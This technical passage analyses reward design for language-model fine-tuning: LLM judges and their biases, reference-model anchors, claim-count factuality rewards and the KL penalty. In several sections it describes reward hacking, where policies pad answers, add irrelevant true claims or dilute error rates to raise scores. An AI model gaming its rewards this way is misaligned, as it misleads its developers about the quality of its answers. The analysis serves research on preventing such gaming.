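The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first it makes all the same factual errors. If both models date Dorothy Hodgkin's Nobel Prize to 1962 instead of 1964, the mistake lowers both scores equally and cancels in the difference. The comparison then depends on other differences between the answers, and the reward doesn't train the policy to correct the date. If the judge makes the same error, a policy answer with the right date may even lose.

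A judge is more likely to share the two models' errors when it is related to them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so a more capable judge makes fewer mistakes but may share a larger fraction of them with the models it compares.

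A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models on grading tasks. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these apparent errors may have come from the human raters, who followed unstated conventions and sometimes disagreed.

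Panels of judges have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for equally correlated errors gives the same figure:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Ignoring the shared errors made an uncertain difference look statistically significant in up to 28 percent of the comparisons between systems. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating the overlap from a small set of trusted examples. But someone outside the panel has to know the right answers, and the set can reveal only the kinds of error it covers.

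### Longer than the reference

If a judge favors longer answers, the reward depends partly on the length of the reference answer. Suppose every extra 100 words adds half a point to the judge's score, regardless of content. A 300-word policy answer then beats an equally good 100-word reference answer with a probability of 0.73, but an equally good 300-word reference answer with a probability of only 0.5. When the reference model is terse, the policy can therefore easily win more comparisons by padding its answers.

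This problem first appeared in leaderboards. In 2024, AlpacaEval added a length-controlled version, which uses a statistical model to remove the effect of length differences from the judge's preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that this raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.81 to 0.95. They used a version of Chatbot Arena that also corrects for style, which may have enlarged the gain. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains that Arena-Hard-v2, a later benchmark, estimates the effect of relative length together with each model's strength. These corrections need a large set of finished verdicts, but a training run has to reward each answer as it arrives, and the policy's typical answer length keeps changing.

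More recent judges still tend to favor longer answers, though to varying degrees. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7 percent of the pairs where it named a winner but human annotators rated a tie. This share ranged from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers much more than the human annotators did, and Phi-4-mini slightly less.

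A policy can learn to exploit this preference. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary GRPO increased its average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the rewards rescaled to discourage length, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training.

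Longer answers can also win because they contain more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question. The judges followed a detailed rubric, and the longer answers met more of its criteria. But one group of writers scored almost the same on average as another (0.868 against 0.875) with answers 2.3 times as long. *Play Favorites* (2025) similarly found that the link between length and judges' scores almost disappeared after adjusting for human ratings of quality.

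With human evaluators, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of content. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had annotators reassess pairs of answers after reversing the usual lengths, so that the answer designed to be better was now the shorter one. Its win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. The annotators may have preferred length itself, or the shorter version may have lost useful content.

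Training methods therefore try to limit the reward for length without penalizing completeness. *SERL* (2025) counts a comparison only if the two answers have similar lengths. That works when a policy's own answers are compared with each other, but if the opponent is a frozen model, the policy's answers could drift so far from that model's in length that few comparisons count. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the largest reward to the shortest winning answer. However, if the judge overlooks an omission, this rule rewards the policy for leaving material out.

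A model's output can grow longer for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferences. When Nvidia's developers trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), they found that most of the added length was in the model's reasoning, which was not shown to the judge. A fairer judge would not have solved the problem, so they added separate incentives for short reasoning and short answers.

### Judges that favor familiar text

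A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. *Play Favorites* compared judges' scores with human ratings of the same answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers well above what the human ratings justified, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks with images. It also found signs of favoritism within the Qwen family, where 9 of 12 pairings of different models showed a positive bias. According to the review in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), some researchers link self-preference to predictability. They suggest that a judge gives higher marks to text to which it assigns a high probability, and that it assigns the highest probability to its own text.

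This matters most when the reference model is also the judge, as in the work of Chen and colleagues discussed in the next section. At the start, the policy's answers are as familiar to the judge as the reference answers, so any favoritism cancels out. As the policy's style changes, only the reference answers keep this advantage. The comparison then acts like a second penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the win rate understates improvements that involve a new style. The size of this effect in training is unknown.

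A judge's preference for its own writing may be small. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. The general preference would cancel out here because both answers come from models.

Using a judge from another model family removes direct self-preference, but *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges favor models that behave like them, even models from other families. The new judge will also have its own biases about length and format.

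### One draw and one verdict

Even a judge without systematic preferences gives noisy verdicts on close pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored two sets of answers an average of 0.19 points apart on a 10-point scale. When it had to choose between them, it named winners, but its choices often changed when the comparison was repeated. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) measured 55.1 percent accuracy for pairs with the smallest difference in quality and 63.5 percent for the next smallest. Even so, it estimated that comparisons were 4.5 times less noisy than absolute scores. Early in training, when the policy and the reference model write very similar answers, a large share of comparisons may be this close.

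Swapping the order of two answers shows whether a judge favors one because of its position. When *PRIMEAPE* asked about overall quality, the judges chose whichever answer came first in 16.4 percent of comparisons and whichever came second in 5.4 percent. The Open Rubric System counts these contradictory verdicts as ties, while *Pairwise Preference Reward* leaves the answers concerned out of the update, which discards some of the training data. Judging both orders also doubles the number of judge calls. Swapping doesn't detect preferences for length or familiar text, because they favor the same answer in either position.

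Sampling the reference answer adds randomness to the reward. Suppose a policy answer is better than 70 percent of the answers the reference model might write. Against a single sampled reference answer, it earns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so the reward has a standard deviation of 0.46. Averaging over four independent reference answers reduces this to 0.23, and averaging over 16 reduces it to 0.11. If only one reference answer is stored per prompt, every comparison on that prompt reuses it, so the error from sampling it never averages out.

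*ArenaRL* (2026) describes an opponent answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token instead of sampling. This removes random variation, but the resulting answer can still be bad. *ArenaRL* also points out that a single opponent gives little information about the difference between two of the policy's answers, since each is compared only with the opponent.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers from the reference model and ranks the policy's answers by how they compare with these. It reports that training results improved with more reference answers. A model trained with the paper's ranking-based rewards, which include a version that compares the policy's answers with one another, scored 41.3 percent on the second version of AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 percent when the rewards used the judge's stated probabilities. More reference answers also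 require more judging, since scoring 16 policy answers in both orders takes 32 calls with one reference answer and 128 with four.

Drawing more samples from the reference model reduces the effect of luck but not of habitual errors. If the model gets a certain fact wrong 95 percent of the time, all four samples will contain the error in 81 percent of cases.

### When the choice of opponent changes the ranking

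A judge's preferences can form a cycle, called an intransitive preference, which makes the reward depend on which answer serves as the opponent. For example, the judge may prefer answer A to answer B, B to the reference answer, and the reference answer to A. The win reward is then 1 for B and 0 for A, so training pushes the policy toward B even though the judge prefers A to B.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments formed cycles on 4.0 percent of prompts when the three models being compared clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5 percent when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the figures were between 21 and 23 percent whether or not the models were close in strength. The policy and the reference model are most alike at the start of training, so cycles should be most common then.

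Averaging over many prompts hides most of this inconsistency. The overall win rates of the 20 models in the study contained no full cycles, but the sizes of the wins were inconsistent. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 percent of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68 percent of the time. These differences were enough to change the leaderboard, and when each of the 20 models in turn served as the fixed opponent, only four kept the same rank in every list. A training reward is more affected by such inconsistencies than a leaderboard because it acts on each prompt separately.

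In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 possible opponents on Arena-Hard-v2 and compared the ranking each produced with a ranking based on all possible pairs. The strongest model, o3, was the worst opponent, with a correlation of 0.82, while the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B reached 0.96. With one of the five judges, the correlation with human rankings ranged from 0.20 to 0.51 depending on the opponent. The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Much of the loss in correlation came from lopsided results, the leaderboard's version of saturation, so intransitivity explains only part of it.

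Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an opponent similar in ability to the models under comparison. A reference model meets this condition when training begins but gradually stops meeting it. They also accept a natural baseline, such as an existing method that a new one should improve on, as long as nobody uses the results to rank the other models against one another. The reference model is such a baseline when it is used to measure the overall win rate. But the win reward goes against their advice, because it uses comparisons with the reference answer to decide which of the policy's own answers to reinforce.

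The remedies for intransitivity work only partly. Judging each pair in both orders, rather than in a random order, reduced cycles by 17 to 44 percent with GPT-4 Turbo but did not help with GPT-3.5 Turbo. An evaluation checklist helped slightly. Letting the judge declare ties, a common remedy for noise, increased both position bias and cycles, so inferring ties from contradictory verdicts seems safer. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the gains from better prompts as limited and proposes cleaning the judge's training data instead.

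Wang, Zhu and colleagues repair cycles in the judge's preferences after collecting its votes. They ask the judge about each pair of answers several times, then look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. This requires comparing the policy's own answers with each other, because developers who compared each answer only with one reference answer would never see a cycle. The repaired ranking may impose an order on answers that the judge cannot consistently rank.

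### Filtering a reference claim by claim

Developers can also correct the reference answer. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this for a customer-support agent at the company T-Tech. Their references were written by human operators, not an earlier model, so the study is only indirect evidence about a frozen reference model.

The operators' replies were mostly correct. But operators could see customer records that the agent could not, so an agent that learned to reproduce their replies would learn to state things it had no way of knowing. A checking program based on GPT-5.2 divided 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for support in the company's documents and the data available to the agent. It verified 74.8 percent of the claims, but only 54.8 percent of the replies were free of unresolved claims or questions. Rejecting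 the other replies would have discarded nearly half the data, whereas filtering individual claims kept three quarters of the factual content.

Stoianov and colleagues then trained agents with different rewards. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that its retrieved evidence supports, and coverage is the share of the operator's claims that the agent's answer includes. The "combined" rewards below balance the two. "Intent match" means the agent's response addressed the customer's need.

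| Reward | Answers flagged for hallucination | Intent match |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Combined, all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Combined, verified claims only | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Filtering the reference reduced hallucinations by 6.6 percentage points but also lowered intent match by 4.3 points. The second row shows that a clean reference achieves little on its own. The agent had an incentive to include the verified claims but none to leave out invented ones, so its own answer needed a check too.

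A later reward gave more weight to precision and added penalties for errors that human reviewers had found. The resulting agent had a hallucination rate of 8.6 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for an agent trained to imitate a stronger model. In a live test, it closed 80.8 percent of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3 percent for the company's older bot. That test compared whole systems, so it does not isolate the filter's effect.

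Copying the references' style was less useful. Another version of the agent earned extra reward for matching templates drawn from operators' answers. A judge that used those templates preferred this version to the final agent in 74.2 percent of comparisons with a clear winner. But with real customers, this version closed 78.6 percent of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4 percent for the final agent.

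The filter makes mistakes. In a test on 100 examples, 66 percent of the problems it flagged were real, and it found 90 percent of the real problems. If these rates held for the whole collection, it would have wrongly rejected about 750 sound claims and let through about 160 unsupported ones among the 6,500 it verified. Stoianov and colleagues accepted the false alarms to miss fewer gaps.

The same method could be applied to a reference model's answers. Because it relies on retrieved evidence, it could catch an error that the policy, the reference model and the judge all share, as long as the documents cover the point. But the method only removes claims, so if the reference answer leaves out an important fact, the policy gets no coverage credit for supplying it.

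## Claim counts and the earlier model's level of detail

After a program splits a reference answer into claims and checks them, developers can also count the supported claims and expect the policy to provide about as many. They need a standard like this because the simplest factuality reward, the share of claims that are correct, is easiest to earn by saying very little.

### Splitting an answer into claims

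A language model first breaks the answer into claims that make sense on their own. The sentence "Dorothy Hodgkin, born in Cairo in 1910, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" makes three claims, about where she was born, when, and what she won. A search engine retrieves documents for each claim, and another model call checks whether the documents support it. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, its factual precision is S/T.

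VeriScore, a common program of this kind, extracts only verifiable claims. It takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

The number of claims depends heavily on the program that counts them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, compared several claim extractors. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model found 8.5 claims per answer, and 46.7 after training to imitate GPT-5's extractions. Even one program's results vary between runs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half the time. A count therefore means little unless it is compared with another from the same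 program, which is a reason to compare the policy with a reference model instead of a fixed number.

VeriScore also counts a true claim as unsupported, just like a false one, if its search finds no evidence for the claim. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points. They also had two annotators label 300 claims. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections.

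### Why precision alone favors saying little

Suppose a model could include five claims in an answer, with chances of 95, 90, 80, 60 and 40 percent of being right. Its expected precision is 95 percent if it makes only the safest claim, 88 percent if it makes the first three, and 73 percent if it makes all five. An extra claim raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer, so the answer with the highest expected precision contains only the safest claim. Vague claims also do well because they are more likely to be right. For example, "Hodgkin was a scientist" is safer than any statement about which molecules she studied.

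Real answers follow a similar pattern. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer answers lose precision mainly because the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably, rather than because early errors lead to later ones. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to create training examples. They deleted claims one by one, starting with those in which a model had the least confidence, until the remaining text reached a chosen level of precision.

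### Paying for detail

One correction adds a reward for the number of supported claims, with diminishing returns:

detail reward = log(1 + S)

With natural logarithms, going from 0 to 12 supported claims adds 2.56 to the reward, and going from 12 to 24 adds another 0.65. One more supported claim always increases the policy's reward.

Another correction sets a target number K, the same for every prompt in a dataset:

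recall at K = the smaller of 1 and S / K

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the evaluated models' answers. F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K, is high only if both are high. Chen and colleagues object that K is partly arbitrary and doesn't reflect how many facts an answer could contain. A median of 20 would be too high for a biography of someone obscure and too low for an overview of a large subject.

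The choice of K also changes results. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies from an untrained Llama model using values of K between 5 and 29, which came from different pools of models. The F1@K scores ranged from 0.442 down to 0.331, a much wider spread than the gaps between most of the training methods they compared.

*FactAlign* (2024) trains on answers labeled good or bad, and an answer is labeled good if its F1@100 score exceeds a threshold. *FactAlign* gives this threshold as 0.75, while Amatya and colleagues describe it as the model's own mean score. A threshold at the earlier model's mean would be an anchor. Roughly half the answers would pass at first, however good or bad the model was, and the labels would carry less information as more answers passed. With a threshold of 0.75 and K at 100, an answer with no errors needs more than 60 supported claims to pass, so a short,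 accurate biography would be labeled bad.

This pressure toward length does not necessarily lead to padding. Amatya and colleagues found that the released *FactAlign* model made 6 percent more supported claims and 19 percent fewer unsupported ones than the model it started from, while the total number of claims barely changed. Their own smaller retraining, without the general-purpose data, did not improve the score.

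Developers can also discourage padding without any target. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty, ε, for every claim. A claim then raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is greater than ε, whatever else the answer contains. With ε at 0.5, the model in the earlier example would make its first four claims and leave out the fifth. The rule needs no reference model, but it still rewards true but irrelevant claims. For evaluation, *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of relevant facts from documents retrieved for each question and measures how many of them the answer covers. This replaces K with a standard specific to the question, but requires more searching.

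### Dividing by the reference model's count

The count reward in the earlier Hodgkin example compared each answer with the reference model's own answer to the same prompt, a standard that is easier to produce. The reward was S / S_ref, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the answer being scored and S_ref is the number in the reference answer. Developers could also leave out the cap.

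No published training reward appears to use this ratio, so its behavior has to be worked out from the formula. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the most similar reward, which scores the policy on how much it covers of a checklist of verified claims taken from the starting model's answers. Adding irrelevant facts doesn't increase that coverage.

Suppose the reference answer makes 24 claims, 12 of them supported. The table compares it with three possible answers from the policy. In the third answer, every claim is true but half are irrelevant to the question.

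| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Ratio | Capped ratio | Precision + ratio | Precision + capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's | 24 | 12 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Short and accurate | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Long, with errors | 40 | 24 | 60% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| Half off topic | 24 | 24 | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

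Without a cap, the long answer gets more than twice the reward of the short one, even though it contains 16 unsupported claims, four more than the reference answer. Unsupported claims don't lower the ratio, so any guess that might be right raises the policy's expected reward. The long answer still scores higher when precision is added to the reward, but not when the ratio is capped.

The half-irrelevant answer has the highest total with or without the cap, but the cap removes the reason for writing it, because the policy could delete the 12 irrelevant claims and still have a capped ratio of 1 and perfect precision. An answer with only 6 relevant facts could still double its ratio by adding 6 irrelevant ones, so the cap removes the incentive to pad only above the reference model's claim count.

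If the reference answer has 3 supported claims instead of 12, all three policy answers reach the cap, as would any answer with three correct facts, so the ratio no longer protects detail. This will happen most often on subjects that the reference model has learned little about or refuses to discuss. Without a cap, the small denominator creates a strong incentive to guess. If the 40-claim answer adds a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, its expected ratio rises by 0.033 while its expected precision falls by only 0.012.

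If the reference answer has no supported claims, the ratio is undefined. Adding 1 to both counts fixes this, but if the ratio is capped, an empty answer gets full marks. Setting a minimum S_ref of, say, 10 still encourages some detail, but it penalizes a policy for admitting that it doesn't know. Developers could also drop the ratio for these prompts, but that leaves no standard for detail on the subjects where the model is most likely to invent things.

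As with a subtracted count, the reference model has no influence in GRPO if the uncapped ratio is the whole reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels S_ref. If the reward is the sum of the ratio and precision, however, S_ref determines how much a supported claim counts relative to precision. One more supported claim adds 0.08 when S_ref is 12 and 0.33 when it is 3.

The reference model's padding also counts toward the standard. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained Llama model's biographies contained 12.0 supported claims on average, of which an automatic filter judged 10.6 relevant. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of more varied factual requests, the figures were 19.9 and 15.9. A policy that kept every relevant fact and dropped the rest would have a ratio of about 0.88 on the biographies and 0.80 on Alpaca-Fact, so it would lose reward even though its responses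 had improved.

### Precision, detail and a win in one reward

Chen and colleagues used the reference model differently, as an opponent and judge. Their reward is

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if the judge prefers the answer to the reference model's, otherwise 0)

and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and of winning.

The reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also the judge. A single prompt contains the question and the policy's answer, with instructions to write another answer and then choose the better of the two, ignoring factual accuracy. This avoids running a separate model to produce reference answers. But the policy's answer is already in the prompt when the reference model writes its own, so the two answers are not independent, and the fixed order prevents swapping them to check for position bias. If the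 judge prefers its own style, that would also bias the comparison against the policy.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 10 answers from the original model and used the one with the highest precision. They then ran a variant of GRPO on about 4,000 prompts, with four answers per prompt and no division by the standard deviation.

The "+1" in the precision term prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the reward, most for short answers. An answer consisting of one supported claim scores only 0.5, while one consisting of ten scores 0.91. A new claim now raises the expected reward if its chance of being right exceeds S/(T + 1), the term's current value. With the five claims from the earlier example, the best answer contains three claims instead of one. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at the same precision, this term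 favors answers with more claims even when λ is zero.

Chen and colleagues tested different weights on six sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o judging the win rate against the original model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
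| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and win | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims by more than a quarter, probably in part because of the "+1". But the answers got worse because they included facts that had little to do with the question. Adding the detail reward improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a model's answer to a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes described him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

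The win term corrected this with a small loss of precision, and the main version of the model uses it without any explicit detail reward. The claim counts could not correct the problem because they did not measure whether the answer addressed the question, which the judge considered when comparing it with the earlier model's answer. The final win rate of 54.4 percent suggests that the term was far from saturated.

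The balance between supported claims and win rate is sensitive to the reward weights. At λ = 0.1, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds about 0.041 to the reward. The win rate falls from 54.4 to 45.7 percent, which subtracts less than 0.009 if the training judge agrees with GPT-4o. The policy therefore gets a higher reward by making more supported claims and winning less often, as it did in the experiment.

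Direct Preference Optimization on pairs chosen for precision reached 67.8 percent precision, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8 percent. A developer who measured only precision would have seen little difference between the two.

All these figures come from automatic evaluators. Chen and colleagues used different models for the training and evaluation versions of VeriScore, so the policy is less likely to have just learned one verifier's mistakes. But both versions count irrelevant claims as supported, and no human checked the results.

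### Irrelevant facts in a smaller reproduction

Amatya and colleagues retrained this method and four others. Their version ran for 400 steps, 11 percent of the original training, and updated a small set of added weights (a rank-32 adapter) instead of the whole model. They trained each method once on their common benchmark, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of about 20 points on each. The number of supported claims fell slightly instead of rising. Because there was so little training, these results show only that the gains do not appear early or with a small adapter, not that the original results are wrong.

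In the reproduction, about 36 percent of the trained model's biographies (178 of 490) contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. The reward did not introduce such claims in this run, since the untrained model averaged 1.4 per biography, against 1.1 after training. The other methods that gave long answers had similar or higher rates, with up to 223 biographies affected. The language model that labeled relevance was also often too strict, since the annotators confirmed only 55 percent of its "irrelevant" labels among claims on which they agreed with each other.

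Still, the reward clearly favors such claims when they occur. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term and 0 on the win term. Another answer replaced a humorist called Shaolin with the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Both answers came from a first run trained without the win term, but the full reward would also have ranked them highly because the win term adds at most 0.1. If the model had only said it had no information, it would have made no claims and scored 0 on precision.

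Under this formula, a little filler can make up for losing the comparison with the reference model. An answer with 24 claims, 12 of them supported, scores 0.48 on the precision term. Adding six irrelevant but certain facts raises this to 0.58, which is enough to offset the loss. Adding twelve instead raises it to 0.65.

When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the win term included, the judge preferred the policy's answer about a third of the time. The win term contributed 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3, and Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. In the original experiment, the term had raised the win rate by 11 points. The shorter training or the small adapter could explain the difference.

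On the common benchmark, the method's only statistically significant improvement in long answers was a gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, measured with irrelevant claims removed and K set to 20. The gain was not significant at K = 23. The trained model's precision on biographies was slightly below the untrained model's when web search supplied the evidence, but significantly above it when Wikipedia did.

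The trained model also lost 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of short answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Nearly all of this loss appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used.

### No reward for an answer with an error

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which doesn't count claims. A verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts them and 0 otherwise. Adding irrelevant facts can't raise the reward of an answer that contains an error or of one that has already earned 1.

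The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several rewards. The table gives the share of incorrect claims in long answers and the score on AlpacaEval, the leaderboard based on win rates.

| Reward | Incorrect claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |

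The VeriScore reward followed an earlier version of the work by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but the description of this comparison includes no win term. The reward's 12.5-point drop on AlpacaEval therefore resembles their precision-only result and is weak evidence about their full reward. The quality judge alone slightly reduced factual accuracy, so a win term could not replace claim checking.

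In biographies, Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. A capped count ratio would barely have penalized this change, since 8.6 / 8.8 is 0.98. A standard based on all claims, or on words, would have penalized the shorter answers heavily for lost detail. This is a good reason to count only supported claims in S_ref.

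The reward itself doesn't discourage the policy from leaving out detail. An empty answer contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims has a 77 percent chance of being free of errors, while one with 24 claims has only a 29 percent chance. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to prevent very short answers. When they set β to 0.001 in one experiment, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. With β at 0.003, the policy kept its level of detail.

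The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* shows theoretically that the method lowers the probability of answers with errors without changing the relative frequencies of error-free answers. This still makes answers shorter on average. Suppose the reference model writes 5-claim and 24-claim answers equally often, with the same 5 percent error rate per claim. A policy that wrote only the error-free answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, would write 5-claim answers 73 percent of the time rather than half.

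Making the reward binary was not enough by itself. When the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5, answer quality still fell. When they rewarded the percentage of claims that the documents did not contradict, the policy wrote less relevant statements. They attribute their method's better results to the combination of judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit. The method still misses invented details that no retrieved document mentions, because nothing contradicts them.

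Another group's results suggest that the starting model matters more than the choice between these two rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used both as baselines for its own method and measured F1 with a fixed K on five benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and 68.1 with Binary RAR. For Qwen3-8B, it went from 65.6 to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with Binary RAR. F1 rewards both precision and detail, so it can stay the same while precision rises and the number of supported claims falls.

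### Diluted denominators

Padding can also lower the penalty for errors. A common penalty for hallucination is the fraction of claims that are wrong. If an answer has 4 wrong claims out of 20, adding 20 trivial but true claims lowers its error rate from 20 percent to 10 percent without correcting anything. *Baichuan-M3* calls this "redundancy-induced dilution". It also describes the opposite problem, in which a strict penalty makes the policy so cautious that its answers become short and less useful.

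To counter dilution, the Baichuan team groups claims with nearly the same meaning and counts each group once. This would also help with a fault that Amatya and colleagues found in VeriScore, which twice counted the statement that a woman was a community leader because the wording differed slightly. The team weights each remaining claim by how closely it matches some sentence in the answer, and the penalty is the weighted share of claims that the verifier refutes or cannot confirm.

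To counter excessive caution, the team multiplies the penalty by a factor that depends on the answer's score, from 0 to 1, on a separate set of medical criteria. The factor is below 0.01 when that score is 0.75, 0.5 when it is 0.85, and above 0.99 when it is 0.95. Answers therefore face almost no penalty for errors until they are useful. The thresholds are fixed, so they don't change with the earlier model's abilities, but somebody has to choose them.

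The verifier refuted 2.45 percent of the final model's claims and could not confirm another 2.07 percent, compared with 4.68 and 3.64 percent for a version trained without the factual penalty. The final model scored only slightly lower on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, at 65.1 compared with 66.2. In a separate comparison, the ordinary penalty reduced errors by a similar amount but caused a much larger loss of medical ability. Because that comparison changed both the claim weighting and the penalty factor, it is unclear which helped more.

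The weighting would not have caught the answer about garden designers. It compares each claim with the sentences of the answer, not with the question, so a claim from an irrelevant sentence matches that sentence closely and keeps a high weight. Grouping removes repetition, but 12 different irrelevant facts still count as 12 claims. The medical criteria have to catch them, as the comparison with the earlier model's answer did for Chen and colleagues.

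## The KL penalty: how it works and what it carries over from the earlier model

Win rewards and claim counts depend on the text of a reference answer. The KL penalty depends on the reference model's probabilities, so it still acts on the policy when every answer wins or reaches the cap on its claim count. With r standing for all the other rewards, training tries to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

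over the policy's own answers. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest average reward would write only the top-scoring answer to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this collapse as unavoidable when reward is the only goal.

### Deriving the best policy

The best policy has the same form as it did for win rates, with r in place of the average win probability:

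π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

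For any two answers, Z cancels:

log-odds under the best policy = log-odds under the reference model + reward difference / β

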